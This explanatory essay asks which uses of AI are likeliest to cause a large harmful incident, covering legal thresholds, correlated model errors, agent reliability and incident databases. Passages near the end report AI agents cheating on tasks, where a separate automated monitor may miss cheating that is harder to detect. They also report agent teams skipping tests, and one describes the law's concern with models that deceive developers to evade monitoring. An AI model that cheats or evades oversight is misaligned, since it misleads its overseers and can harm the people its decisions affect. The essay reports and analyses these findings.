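# Which uses of AI are most likely to cause a large harmful incident

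## What counts as a large AI incident

When an AI system contributes to harm, regulators and researchers call it an AI incident, but they disagree about how much harm makes an incident large. In *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen* (June 2025), the software engineer Sean Goedecke guessed that the first big disaster from a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would involve an AI agent that a government or company had connected to "a debt-recovery, healthcare or landlord system". The agent would harass people, deny them cover or evict them. He reasoned that agents act by themselves, while every other use of AI leaves a person to carry out the action.

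Whether Goedecke is right depends heavily on which harms are counted. His essay opens with railway and airline crashes and measures them in deaths, but his guess is about harassment, refused insurance cover and evictions, most of which don't directly kill anyone. If an AI agent wrongly evicted 5,000 households next year and no one died, anyone counting deaths would say the disaster had not yet happened, even though 5,000 households had lost their homes.

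### Agents and the settings they work in

An AI agent is an AI model that completes a task by repeatedly taking actions, such as calls, messages, payments or computer commands, without a person approving each one. Goedecke uses the programmers' shorthand "tools in a loop". If a flight is cancelled, an ordinary chatbot suggests another when asked, while an agent searches the timetable, books the seat, pays the difference and emails the hotel. When Goedecke wrote, he considered research and coding the only fields where agents were proven to work, because earlier models had gone off track after a few steps.

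The same model can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another, so it is useful to forecast incidents by deployment setting, which includes how the system is used, whom it affects, what it can do and what checks are in place. For example, a pharmacy might put a language model on its telephone line to let patients reorder or cancel repeat prescriptions, with a pharmacist checking each order before it goes out. If the pharmacy drops that check to save time, the same model is now in a different deployment setting.

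### The official thresholds

Legislators have set very different thresholds for serious harm. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the wording used in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, covers the developers of the most powerful models, and AGORA, an archive of AI laws, provides its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's threshold. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, cannot legislate, but Perset and Aranda's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), written for the OECD, offers draft definitions that governments can adopt.

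| Text | Term | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Serious incident | One death or serious harm to one person's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Definition applies since 2 February 2025; most reporting duties bite later (see below) |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | January 2026 |
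| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Same as California | 1 January 2027 |
| OECD | Serious AI incident | Close to the EU list, with no numbers | Published May 2024; not law |
| OECD | AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope | Published May 2024; not law |

The definitions in the EU AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's (2025) answers to common questions. The Act also requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*), a duty that formally starts on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety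 laws already cover. Until then, the reporting duty covers few systems. Obligations for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" began on 2 August 2025, and these developers report to the EU's AI Office, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025).

The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that California's law would take effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

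The European threshold is one death, while the American one is more than 50. Fifty is not a natural cutoff. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that an earlier version of New York's act set the threshold at 100 people.

The American laws also restrict what the AI must have done. They cover only a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and they require that it materially contribute to the harm in one of these ways:

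- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The disaster Goedecke considers most plausible could happen in California without counting as a catastrophe under the state's AI safety law. If a debt-collection agent sent false demands to 400,000 people over two years and each of them paid $3,000, the loss would be $1.2 billion, which is above the money threshold. The law would probably still not cover it, because an honest mistake about who owes what is not normally theft or extortion, and 400,000 demands over two years are hard to describe as a single incident. The debt collector may also have bought a cheaper model that falls below the computing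 threshold.

The European definition would probably cover the same case early, at the first breach of a law that protects fundamental rights. Unlike the OECD's wording, it does not require the breach to be serious. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, nevertheless think that it excludes many harms that are serious by any commonsense standard. Their view may stem partly from how little the definition spells out. Perset and Aranda list psychological harm under health and financial loss under property, while the Act's definition mentions neither.

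Unlike the European definition, the American laws also require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even when nobody has been harmed. The OECD would call such a case a "hazard" because it reserves "incident" for actual harm.

### One event, or thousands of small ones

Accumulated harm comes from many separate wrong decisions over months or years, unlike a train crash, which happens at a single time and place. Goedecke's guess is mostly about accumulated harm, and he takes as his model Robodebt, an Australian benefit-recovery scheme that caused harm in this way.

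The official texts differ on whether smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. Perset and Aranda chose the phrase "event, circumstance or series of events" to allow for this, and they also allow for harm that continues over a long time. The EU's definition of "serious incident" has no such phrase. The European Commission text has a second category, "widespread infringement", for unlawful acts that harm people's collective interests across borders. One version requires harm to residents of at least two member states besides the one where the act or the company is based. The other requires the same operator to be doing the same thing in at least three member states at once. Providers of high-risk systems will have two days to report a widespread infringement. Both versions depend on the number of countries rather than the number of people, so a faulty eviction system whose effects stayed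 within Germany would not qualify, however many tenants it affected.

The practical difficulty is counting incidents, which Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's unsolved problems. Nobody has settled when an incident begins and ends, or whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The counting method can change a total by several orders of magnitude. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two matching records describing two cases. For 2025 they found twelve records, and the software they used to read them estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few records described whole populations of users. Records rose sixfold, while cases rose at least five-thousandfold. Neither increase shows whether chatbots became more dangerous,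 since use and reporting changed too.

Size is also only part of a harm's severity. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's introduction to its definitions, adds whether the harm can recur and whether it can be reversed. A collector can refund a wrong $3,000 demand, but it is much harder to undo the harm to a family that has lost its home, moved a child to another school and acquired an eviction record. A threshold in dollars would rate the two harms about the same if the sums matched.

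"Large" means little without a stated threshold. Fifty deaths in an afternoon and 50,000 wrong bills over three years can both be large incidents, but a forecast about one provides little evidence about the other.

### Malfunction, careless use and misuse

The same tenant can be harmed by a malfunction, careless use or deliberate misuse. In a malfunction, the system does something its makers did not intend, such as reading "paid" as "unpaid". In careless use, the system works as designed, but the deployer, the organisation that uses it, is at fault, for instance because it supplied a ledger that is six weeks out of date or gave tenants no way to object. In deliberate misuse, a fraudster might have an AI agent write fake eviction notices and collect the supposed arrears.

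Official definitions tend to group deliberate misuse with careless use. Perset and Aranda count both intentional and unintentional misuse as "use" of an AI system. The AI Act's "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers any use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. That breadth makes sense for compensating victims but is unhelpful for forecasting, because a fraudster looks for the weakest target, whereas malfunctions and carelessness occur wherever organisations happen to install the systems. Which everyday use will go badly wrong depends mainly on malfunction and careless use, while deliberate misuse matters chiefly in cyberattacks and war.

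Goedecke makes a related distinction between "misguided" agents, which make mistakes, and "misaligned" AI, which is actively malicious. He expects misaligned AI to contribute little to the disaster he has in mind, because any organization that connects an agent to a high-stakes system will probably be a government or a large company, and cautious enough to choose a proven model. He may be right, but choosing a safe model is only a small part of deploying it safely, since even a well-behaved model can evict the wrong people if it is given the wrong ledger.

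### Did the AI cause it?

The usual test for attribution is whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. In a hypothetical case, an AI system at a letting company recommends evicting a tenant who has paid her rent, because it credited her payment to the flat next door. The property manager has sixty recommendations to get through before lunch and signs this one with the rest. The tenant moves out before anyone finds the mistake.

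To apply the test, we have to state what would have happened without the AI system. If the manager would have opened the ledger and seen the payment, the tenant would still have her home, so the AI system was a cause of the harm. If the company would have used an old spreadsheet with the same crossed entry, the eviction would have gone ahead anyway, so the AI system was not a cause. The manager's signature doesn't change either answer, but it makes the manager a cause as well, since two minutes of checking would have prevented the eviction. This kind of test often identifies several causes, but it doesn't determine who is to blame.

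Laws and commentators differ on how to treat a person's sign-off on an AI system's output. The European definition covers systems that "directly or indirectly" lead to the harm, so a case would probably still count if a person had signed off. The Act's text, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a report once the provider has established a causal link or its "reasonable likelihood", and if someone dies, a suspicion is enough. In California, one of the main routes to coverage applies only where there was no meaningful human oversight, and lawyers could dispute whether a person who signs off sixty times in a morning is providing it.

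Goedecke would give the signature more weight. He discusses two other candidates for the first disaster, a mass shooter whom a chatbot has encouraged and a government that makes bad policy on AI advice, but rates both lower because the harm is harder to attribute to AI. He doubts that language models are persuasive enough to turn anybody into a mass shooter, and he thinks bad policy is ultimately the government's fault. He bets that agents will cause the first *widely recognised* disaster. An AI system whose every recommendation gets a hurried signature could do as much damage earlier without being widely recognised as the cause, because the public blamed the company or the ministry. His argument that a human stands between non-agent AI and the action is weakest here, because the letting company had a human in that position and it made no difference.

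With thousands of decisions, the test becomes a comparison of totals. Suppose the letting company's system handles 100,000 cases and wrongly recommends eviction in 2 per cent of them, while clerks working alone would have been wrong in 1.5 per cent. The system's errors affect 2,000 households, 500 more than the clerks' errors would have. Both figures are correct, but no one could identify the 500 additional households, which makes accumulated harm awkward for courts and for anyone compiling a list of incidents.

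### Language models, or all AI

Goedecke counts only language models. In a footnote, he acknowledges that AI more broadly has already been involved in many more deaths, through self-driving and industrial accidents, military targeting and autonomous drones. If we include all AI and set the threshold at fifty deaths, self-driving cars and military uses become much stronger candidates than debt collection, and it is no longer obvious that the first disaster is still to come. His guess looks far better if we consider only language models and count people wrongly evicted or refused treatment.

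The exclusion depends on the type of model, but systems are starting to combine types. Goedecke describes early general-purpose robots in which a language model directs a second model that controls the motors, and he classes them as agents. A vehicle or weapon controlled this way would no longer be excluded.

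## How a routine error grows into a large harm

Any organisation that decides cases in bulk gets some of them wrong, with or without AI, and most of the mistakes stay small. A rough estimate of their total cost takes five numbers:

expected harm = number of cases × chance of error × authority to act × share not corrected × harm per case

Authority to act means the share of the system's outputs that take effect without effective human approval. "Expected" means the statistical average over many possible years, so it doesn't predict any particular year.

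Suppose a debt-collection system handles 1,000,000 accounts a year and gets 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, wrong. Half of these errors take effect without a real check, so 5,000 people receive a wrong demand. Four-fifths of them get the demand withdrawn before it costs them anything, and the remaining 1,000 lose $2,000 each. The total harm for the year is $2 million.

Now suppose a change in the format of the payment records makes the system overstate every balance by $2,000, and nobody corrects any of the results. Half of the outputs still take effect, so 500,000 people lose $2,000 each, a total of $1 billion. This is a shared fault, meaning one defect in a model, rule or data source that makes many cases go wrong together. The chance of error rose a hundredfold and the share of errors not corrected rose fivefold, so the harm is 500 times larger.

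The number of wrong demands and the share left uncorrected would probably rise together. In an ordinary year, the company's complaints staff reverse 4,000 wrong demands. If 500,000 went out and staff could still reverse only 4,000, they would correct fewer than 1 per cent of the errors.

Public test scores for AI models rarely provide more than one of the five numbers. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They found that 79 per cent relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harms. As a partial remedy, they suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make the request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8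 per cent) and hateful or toxic ones (95.1 per cent). But hateful requests are nearly three times as common in real conversations, so the model's estimated failures are about 7 per 100,000 queries for hate and 1 per 100,000 for self-harm. The adjusted figure still leaves out everything that happens after the model answers.

### Why the average hides the worst year

Two systems can have the same expected number of errors per year but very different worst years. If a system handles 1,000,000 cases a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of error, it will average 1,000 errors a year. If the errors are also independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32. Roughly two years in three will have between 968 and 1,032 errors, and a year with 2,000 will practically never happen, so a manager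 can budget for the errors.

Another system makes no scattered errors, but each year it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on all of its million cases, so it also averages 1,000 errors a year. After ten years it would have a 99 per cent chance of a spotless record, and the company would reasonably cite that record when a regulator asked.

Real systems mostly fall between the two, and even a weak correlation between errors can make the number of errors vary much more. If the errors in any two cases have a correlation of ρ, the variance (the standard deviation squared) is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of cases and p is the chance of error in each. A ρ of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 32 to about 3,160.

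Decisions from one AI system are seldom independent, because the same model applies the same instructions to every case. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested language models on rules about who qualifies for a benefit and which insurance claims a policy covers. The models made mistakes on chains of exceptions, where one clause cancels another. In the March 2026 tests, every error was a rejection of a valid case. The case the models got wrong most often concerned a 59-year-old veteran. Errors like these don't offset each other, and they fall repeatedly on the same kind of person.

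Some of those failures had disappeared when the researchers repeated the tests about six weeks later. Claude Opus 4.6's score on one set of rules rose from 89.7 to 98.5 per cent, under the same model name and with no announced change of version. A company that had tested the model in March would have been using one that behaved differently in April, without knowing it. The paper promotes a fixed rule engine as the alternative, and its cases come from a test suite, so its results don't show how often a real claims office would make such errors.

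### One fault in many companies

A shared fault can also spread between companies if they buy the same model or similar ones. It could then affect all of them at once, as a blight can destroy every field planted with the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that when competitors all rely on one algorithm, it can do damage even without such a shared failure.

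In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a common algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. Under two fairly natural conditions, there is a level of algorithm accuracy at which each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two hires are worse on average than if both firms had used their own evaluators. The loss comes from the second hire. If the second firm also uses the algorithm, it takes the second name on a list that may contain mistakes. Its own evaluator would rank the pool independently, and that evaluator's first choice, if still available, is better on average than the algorithm's second.

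*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concluded that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The two results are compatible, since a real loss can be modest. Neither applies well to debts or medical cover. In a hiring market somebody gets the job, so one applicant's loss is partly another's gain, but if five insurers wrongly refuse the same treatment, no other patient receives it instead.

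Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Across 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger proportion of them in common.

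Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent (0.75^20). Some of that gap presumably reflects poor fit rather than error, because all the employers used the same job description.

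Correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all of them fail at once. For example, suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. These figures are consistent with either none or exactly two models failing on each question, so that all three never fail together. They are also consistent with either one or all three failing on each question, in which case all three fail together a quarter of the time.

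Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 per cent. Because there were only 17 such problems, the uncertainty is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. An error in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong.

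Some measurements of shared error need more scepticism. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. But when an event surprises everyone, all forecasters err in the same direction, even if they worked independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that agreement is excessive only relative to a baseline, and that monoculture will appear almost anywhere if the baseline ignores how hard the questions are.

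Switching to another vendor's model therefore probably protects a company less than it hopes. Still, rival landlords' systems won't necessarily evict the same tenants on the same day, because each landlord has its own ledger and instructions. A fault is more likely to spread between companies when one bad update reaches them all through a shared model or a shared supplier of credit or payment data.

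### Complex interactions and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that small faults will inevitably lead to some serious accidents in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. Coupling is tight when each step triggers the next so quickly or rigidly that nobody has time to intervene.

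Complex interaction and tight coupling could both arise in a letting company. Suppose its bank shortens the reference numbers on incoming payments, and the company's software files those payments as unidentified. An AI agent then finds no rent on record and issues an eviction notice. This is a complex interaction because no single part has broken, and the engineer who tested the agent never saw the bank's change. Whether it becomes tightly coupled depends on the time between the notice and the eviction. If a clerk posts notices on Fridays, staff have a few days to question why there are so many. If the agent sends them within seconds and books the court filing itself, staff lose that chance to catch the error.

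Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Perrow by studying organisations that would be expected to have disasters but mostly hadn't, including air traffic control, naval aircraft carriers and nuclear power stations. They called these high-reliability organisations and credited their record to spare capacity, constant training, attention to near misses, and allowing junior staff to stop an operation. For example, any member of the deck crew on an aircraft carrier can halt a landing.

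In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) doubted that these lessons help much with complex, high-risk systems. Cost-cutting is also a more ordinary obstacle in AI. A letting company that buys an AI agent to save on staff is unlikely to drill the remaining staff like an aircraft carrier's crew.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) criticises both schools of thought named in its title, partly for confusing reliability with safety. For example, an AI agent that follows its instructions perfectly while using an out-of-date ledger is reliable but not safe.

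Perrow's theory fits some uses of AI better than others. Trading and software updates are tightly coupled, as Knight Capital's losses and the CrowdStrike outage showed. Debt recovery usually allows weeks between a demand and a payment in which to correct errors. When harm accumulates there for years, as it did under Robodebt, the organisation has failed to stop it despite having time to do so.

### How reliable agents are now

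An accuracy score doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by giving agents each task five times. They score a task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and average the scores over all tasks. Suppose two agents both have an accuracy of 80 per cent. The first gets 80 tasks out of 100 right every time and the other 20 wrong every time, so its consistency is 1. The second has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task, so its consistency is about 0.36.

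Because the first agent consistently fails the same 20 tasks, a deployer can find them by testing and send them to staff. If nobody tests, the agent fails every customer who brings one of those tasks, and asking again doesn't help.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks: GAIA, which consists of web research tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none in research. Consistency stayed low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Recent models showed more improvement in judging their own chances of success and in following rules. The most common violation in customer service was a wrong charge or refund.

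Two benchmarks cover little of what agents do at work, and stronger models have appeared since. Answer keys can also be wrong. Researchers had earlier found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. An average over such tasks also does little to help forecast disasters, because most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes.

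Teams of agents add another way to fail. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent, and then a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model, to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No software could meet both requirements. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95 per cent target, at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

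Mythos Preview, the most capable Anthropic model in the experiment, showed the largest gap. The software its teams built had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than that of the software it built alone. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the missed patients or try to fix the fault. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap.

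On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gaps less well than on the first task. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves alone or how a team did on another task.

The 59 points are not a forecast for hospitals, because the patient records were synthetic, all five models were Anthropic's, and the conflicting goals forced every agent to sacrifice either money or patients. People also leave problems to each other, and Srinivasan and colleagues did not test human teams on the same job for comparison.

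Another measurable failure is cheating, in which an agent earns credit for a task without doing it. For example, a debt-collection agent might mark a debtor's identity as verified without checking it. The security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026 that records how often agents cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The highest rates were 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

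Gray Swan warns that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, so small rates add up. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, a fleet of agents with 10,000 opportunities a day would cheat about 80 times a day. But the tracker doesn't measure how many opportunities ordinary work offers, and the rate depends on the test. Opus 5.5 cheated 11 per cent of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

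Tests can also undercount cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the agents' records may miss some cases. The harm could also grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that the institute expects more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and do more damage.

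### What a person in the loop can catch

A system can have authority to act without being an agent, although Goedecke assumes that every use of AI except agents leaves the action to a person. An insurer could have a language model label each claim "pay" or "refuse" and let ordinary software send the letters. The model produces one word per claim and does nothing else, so it is not an agent in Goedecke's sense, but no person reviews a refusal before it goes out. Robodebt, Goedecke's own example, automated debt recovery without a language model.

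Sometimes the only person in a position to catch an AI system's error is the person it harms. Rabanser and colleagues include a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice among their examples of costly failures. A shopkeeper who follows such advice takes the action herself, but only because she had no reason to doubt the chatbot.

Even when an employee approves each output, she may accept the computer's recommendation without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. If the property manager has a three-hour morning to sign sixty recommendations, she has about three minutes for each. If the system is right 99 times out of 100, she has to open a hundred ledgers, on average, to find one mistake, and she will probably stop opening them long before that. If she catches 30 per cent of the wrong recommendations, the other 70 per cent take effect, even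 though the company's policy gives the system no authority to act.

Even a diligent reviewer may miss an error in the records the AI used, because she checks its recommendation against those same records. If a tenant's rent went unrecorded because the bank changed its reference numbers, she opens the ledger, finds no payment and signs off on the recommendation. To catch the error, she would have to look outside the system, perhaps by phoning the tenant.

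Review works better when checking takes little effort and the reviewer has the skill to do it. Rabanser and colleagues note that AI coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. The programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but a claims clerk can't run a similar test to see whether a patient needs an operation.

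A company might replace the reviewer with a second AI model, but models miss errors that they would make themselves. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models because it marks their wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake. Choosing a judge from another company may not help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, on one test, the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and open-weight models, whose developers publish their parameters, was only 0.07, so a weaker but different model may give a more useful second opinion. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap either, even when they were told to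 look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it.

Goedecke is right about speed. Even a careless manager who signs 120 recommendations a day gets through only about 30,000 in a working year. An agent could send that many notices in an hour. Requiring a human signature limits how many cases can go wrong before somebody notices, even when the signer catches few errors. Agents remove that limit, which makes sudden large incidents more likely, though large incidents can also build up slowly without agents.

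### Six factors for comparing settings

Six factors help to compare the settings in which organisations use AI:

| Factor | Meaning | Effect on the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | How many decisions or actions the system handles in a period | Sets the most people a fault could reach |
| Authority to act | The share of outputs that take effect without effective human approval | Turns wrong outputs into wrong actions |
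| Shared fault | One defect in a model, rule or data source that makes many cases go wrong together | Raises the chance of error for many cases at once |
| Time to detection | How long wrong actions continue before someone notices and stops them | Limits how many cases the fault reaches |
| Recourse | The affected person's practical ability to have a wrong decision reversed before it does harm | Lowers the share not corrected |
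| Harm per case | The loss from one wrong action that nobody corrects | Multiplies everything else |

How long a fault goes undetected can matter as much as the fault itself. The debt-collection system with 1,000,000 accounts a year handles 4,000 a day over 250 working days. If staff discover the overstated balances after two days, the fault has affected 8,000 accounts. Half of the demands take effect, so at $2,000 each the loss is at most $8 million. If staff take three months to discover them, the fault has affected about 250,000 accounts and the loss could be $250 million.

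Recourse and time to detection are often linked, because complaints are one of the main ways an organisation learns that something is wrong. If debtors can reach a person with the power to open the file, a few hundred calls about the same $2,000 might expose the fault within days. But if another AI system answers the calls using the same payment records, it will confirm the debt to each caller.

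## What incident records show about where harm occurs

Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, but nearly all of these reports come from the news, so the databases may not show which uses of AI do the most harm. For example, if a debt-collection system overcharges thousands of people, the case will appear only if somebody notices, blames the AI and tells a journalist.

### Who compiles the records

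The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers to send in news articles, court filings and social media posts. Editors group these into incidents, and they accept alleged harms and near misses as well as proven harms. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database, it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions.

The OECD instead uses software to identify incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage of the same event will probably become a separate entry.

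The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September, an increase of roughly 24 a day. Many of these entries describe no harm. On 1 December, for example, the monitor listed a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligent AI could wipe up to $500 trillion off global asset values. It classed the warning as a hazard and included "real estate" among the affected industries, so a count of real-estate entries meant to show how AI affects tenants would include it.

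*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) kept only the entries in the OECD monitor in which an AI system had contributed to actual harm, then merged duplicates. Its final dataset had 6,129 incidents from the monitor, about a third of the monitor's entries at the time, and 2,872 from the AIID and a similar collection called AIAAIC.

The AI Incident Tracker, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses a language model to read the AIID's reports and grade each incident for its cause, the type of risk and the severity of ten kinds of harm. It adds no incidents of its own. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers graded ten incidents separately and then settled on agreed answers. The researchers compared eight models' grades with those answers.

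Several models agreed with those answers on severity at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but the reviewers' agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the risk levels in the EU AI Act, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human standard on every measure, though they had developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) had estimated from spot checks that about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The tracker is therefore more useful for sorting incidents into broad types than for picking out the worst ones.

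*RiskNet*, the largest of these collections, draws on Chinese and English news. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used language models to find 264,776 reports of specific AI incidents among about 683 million items, then grouped the reports into 54,386 incidents. Their software tends to split one incident into several. In a test with 351 known incidents, it produced 476 groups. If it split incidents at the same rate throughout the collection, the true total would be nearer 40,000.

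### What the counts show

In MIT's classification of the full AI Incident Database (AIID), the largest of seven broad types of risk is deliberate misuse by "malicious actors", which is mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Failures and limitations of AI systems come second. About half of all the incidents were intentional, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved was making deepfake videos. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews found that deepfakes accounted for 179 of the 346 incidents logged in 2025.

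A more recent batch gives a better idea of the settings. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026:

| Group | Incidents added |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy, news and other formal documents | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Fake sexual images | 12 |
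| Privacy, reputation and other misuse of fake media | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 |
| Public authorities and automated decisions by institutions | 8 |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Atherton, who edits these roundups, warns against treating the size of each group as a measure of how often such incidents occur, because the groups partly reflect what the editors were researching. Fourteen of the 25 political incidents concern Kosovo, where Atherton had gone back through local coverage to find cases the international press had missed. Without those fourteen, political influence would fall from second place to joint sixth.

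Each incident also counts once, whatever its size. Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and this counts as one incident, while the crashes of two delivery robots into bus shelters in Chicago count as two.

In RiskNet, by contrast, the largest category is "lack of capability or robustness", meaning that an AI system doesn't work well or reliably enough, at 19.78 per cent. The category of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm is second at 18.16 per cent, and fraud, scams and manipulation is third at 11.75 per cent.

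Part of the disagreement comes from the sources, because Chinese newspapers and English-speaking volunteers will notice different incidents. About two-thirds of RiskNet's incident reports come from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI, and only about 1 per cent come from the AIID.

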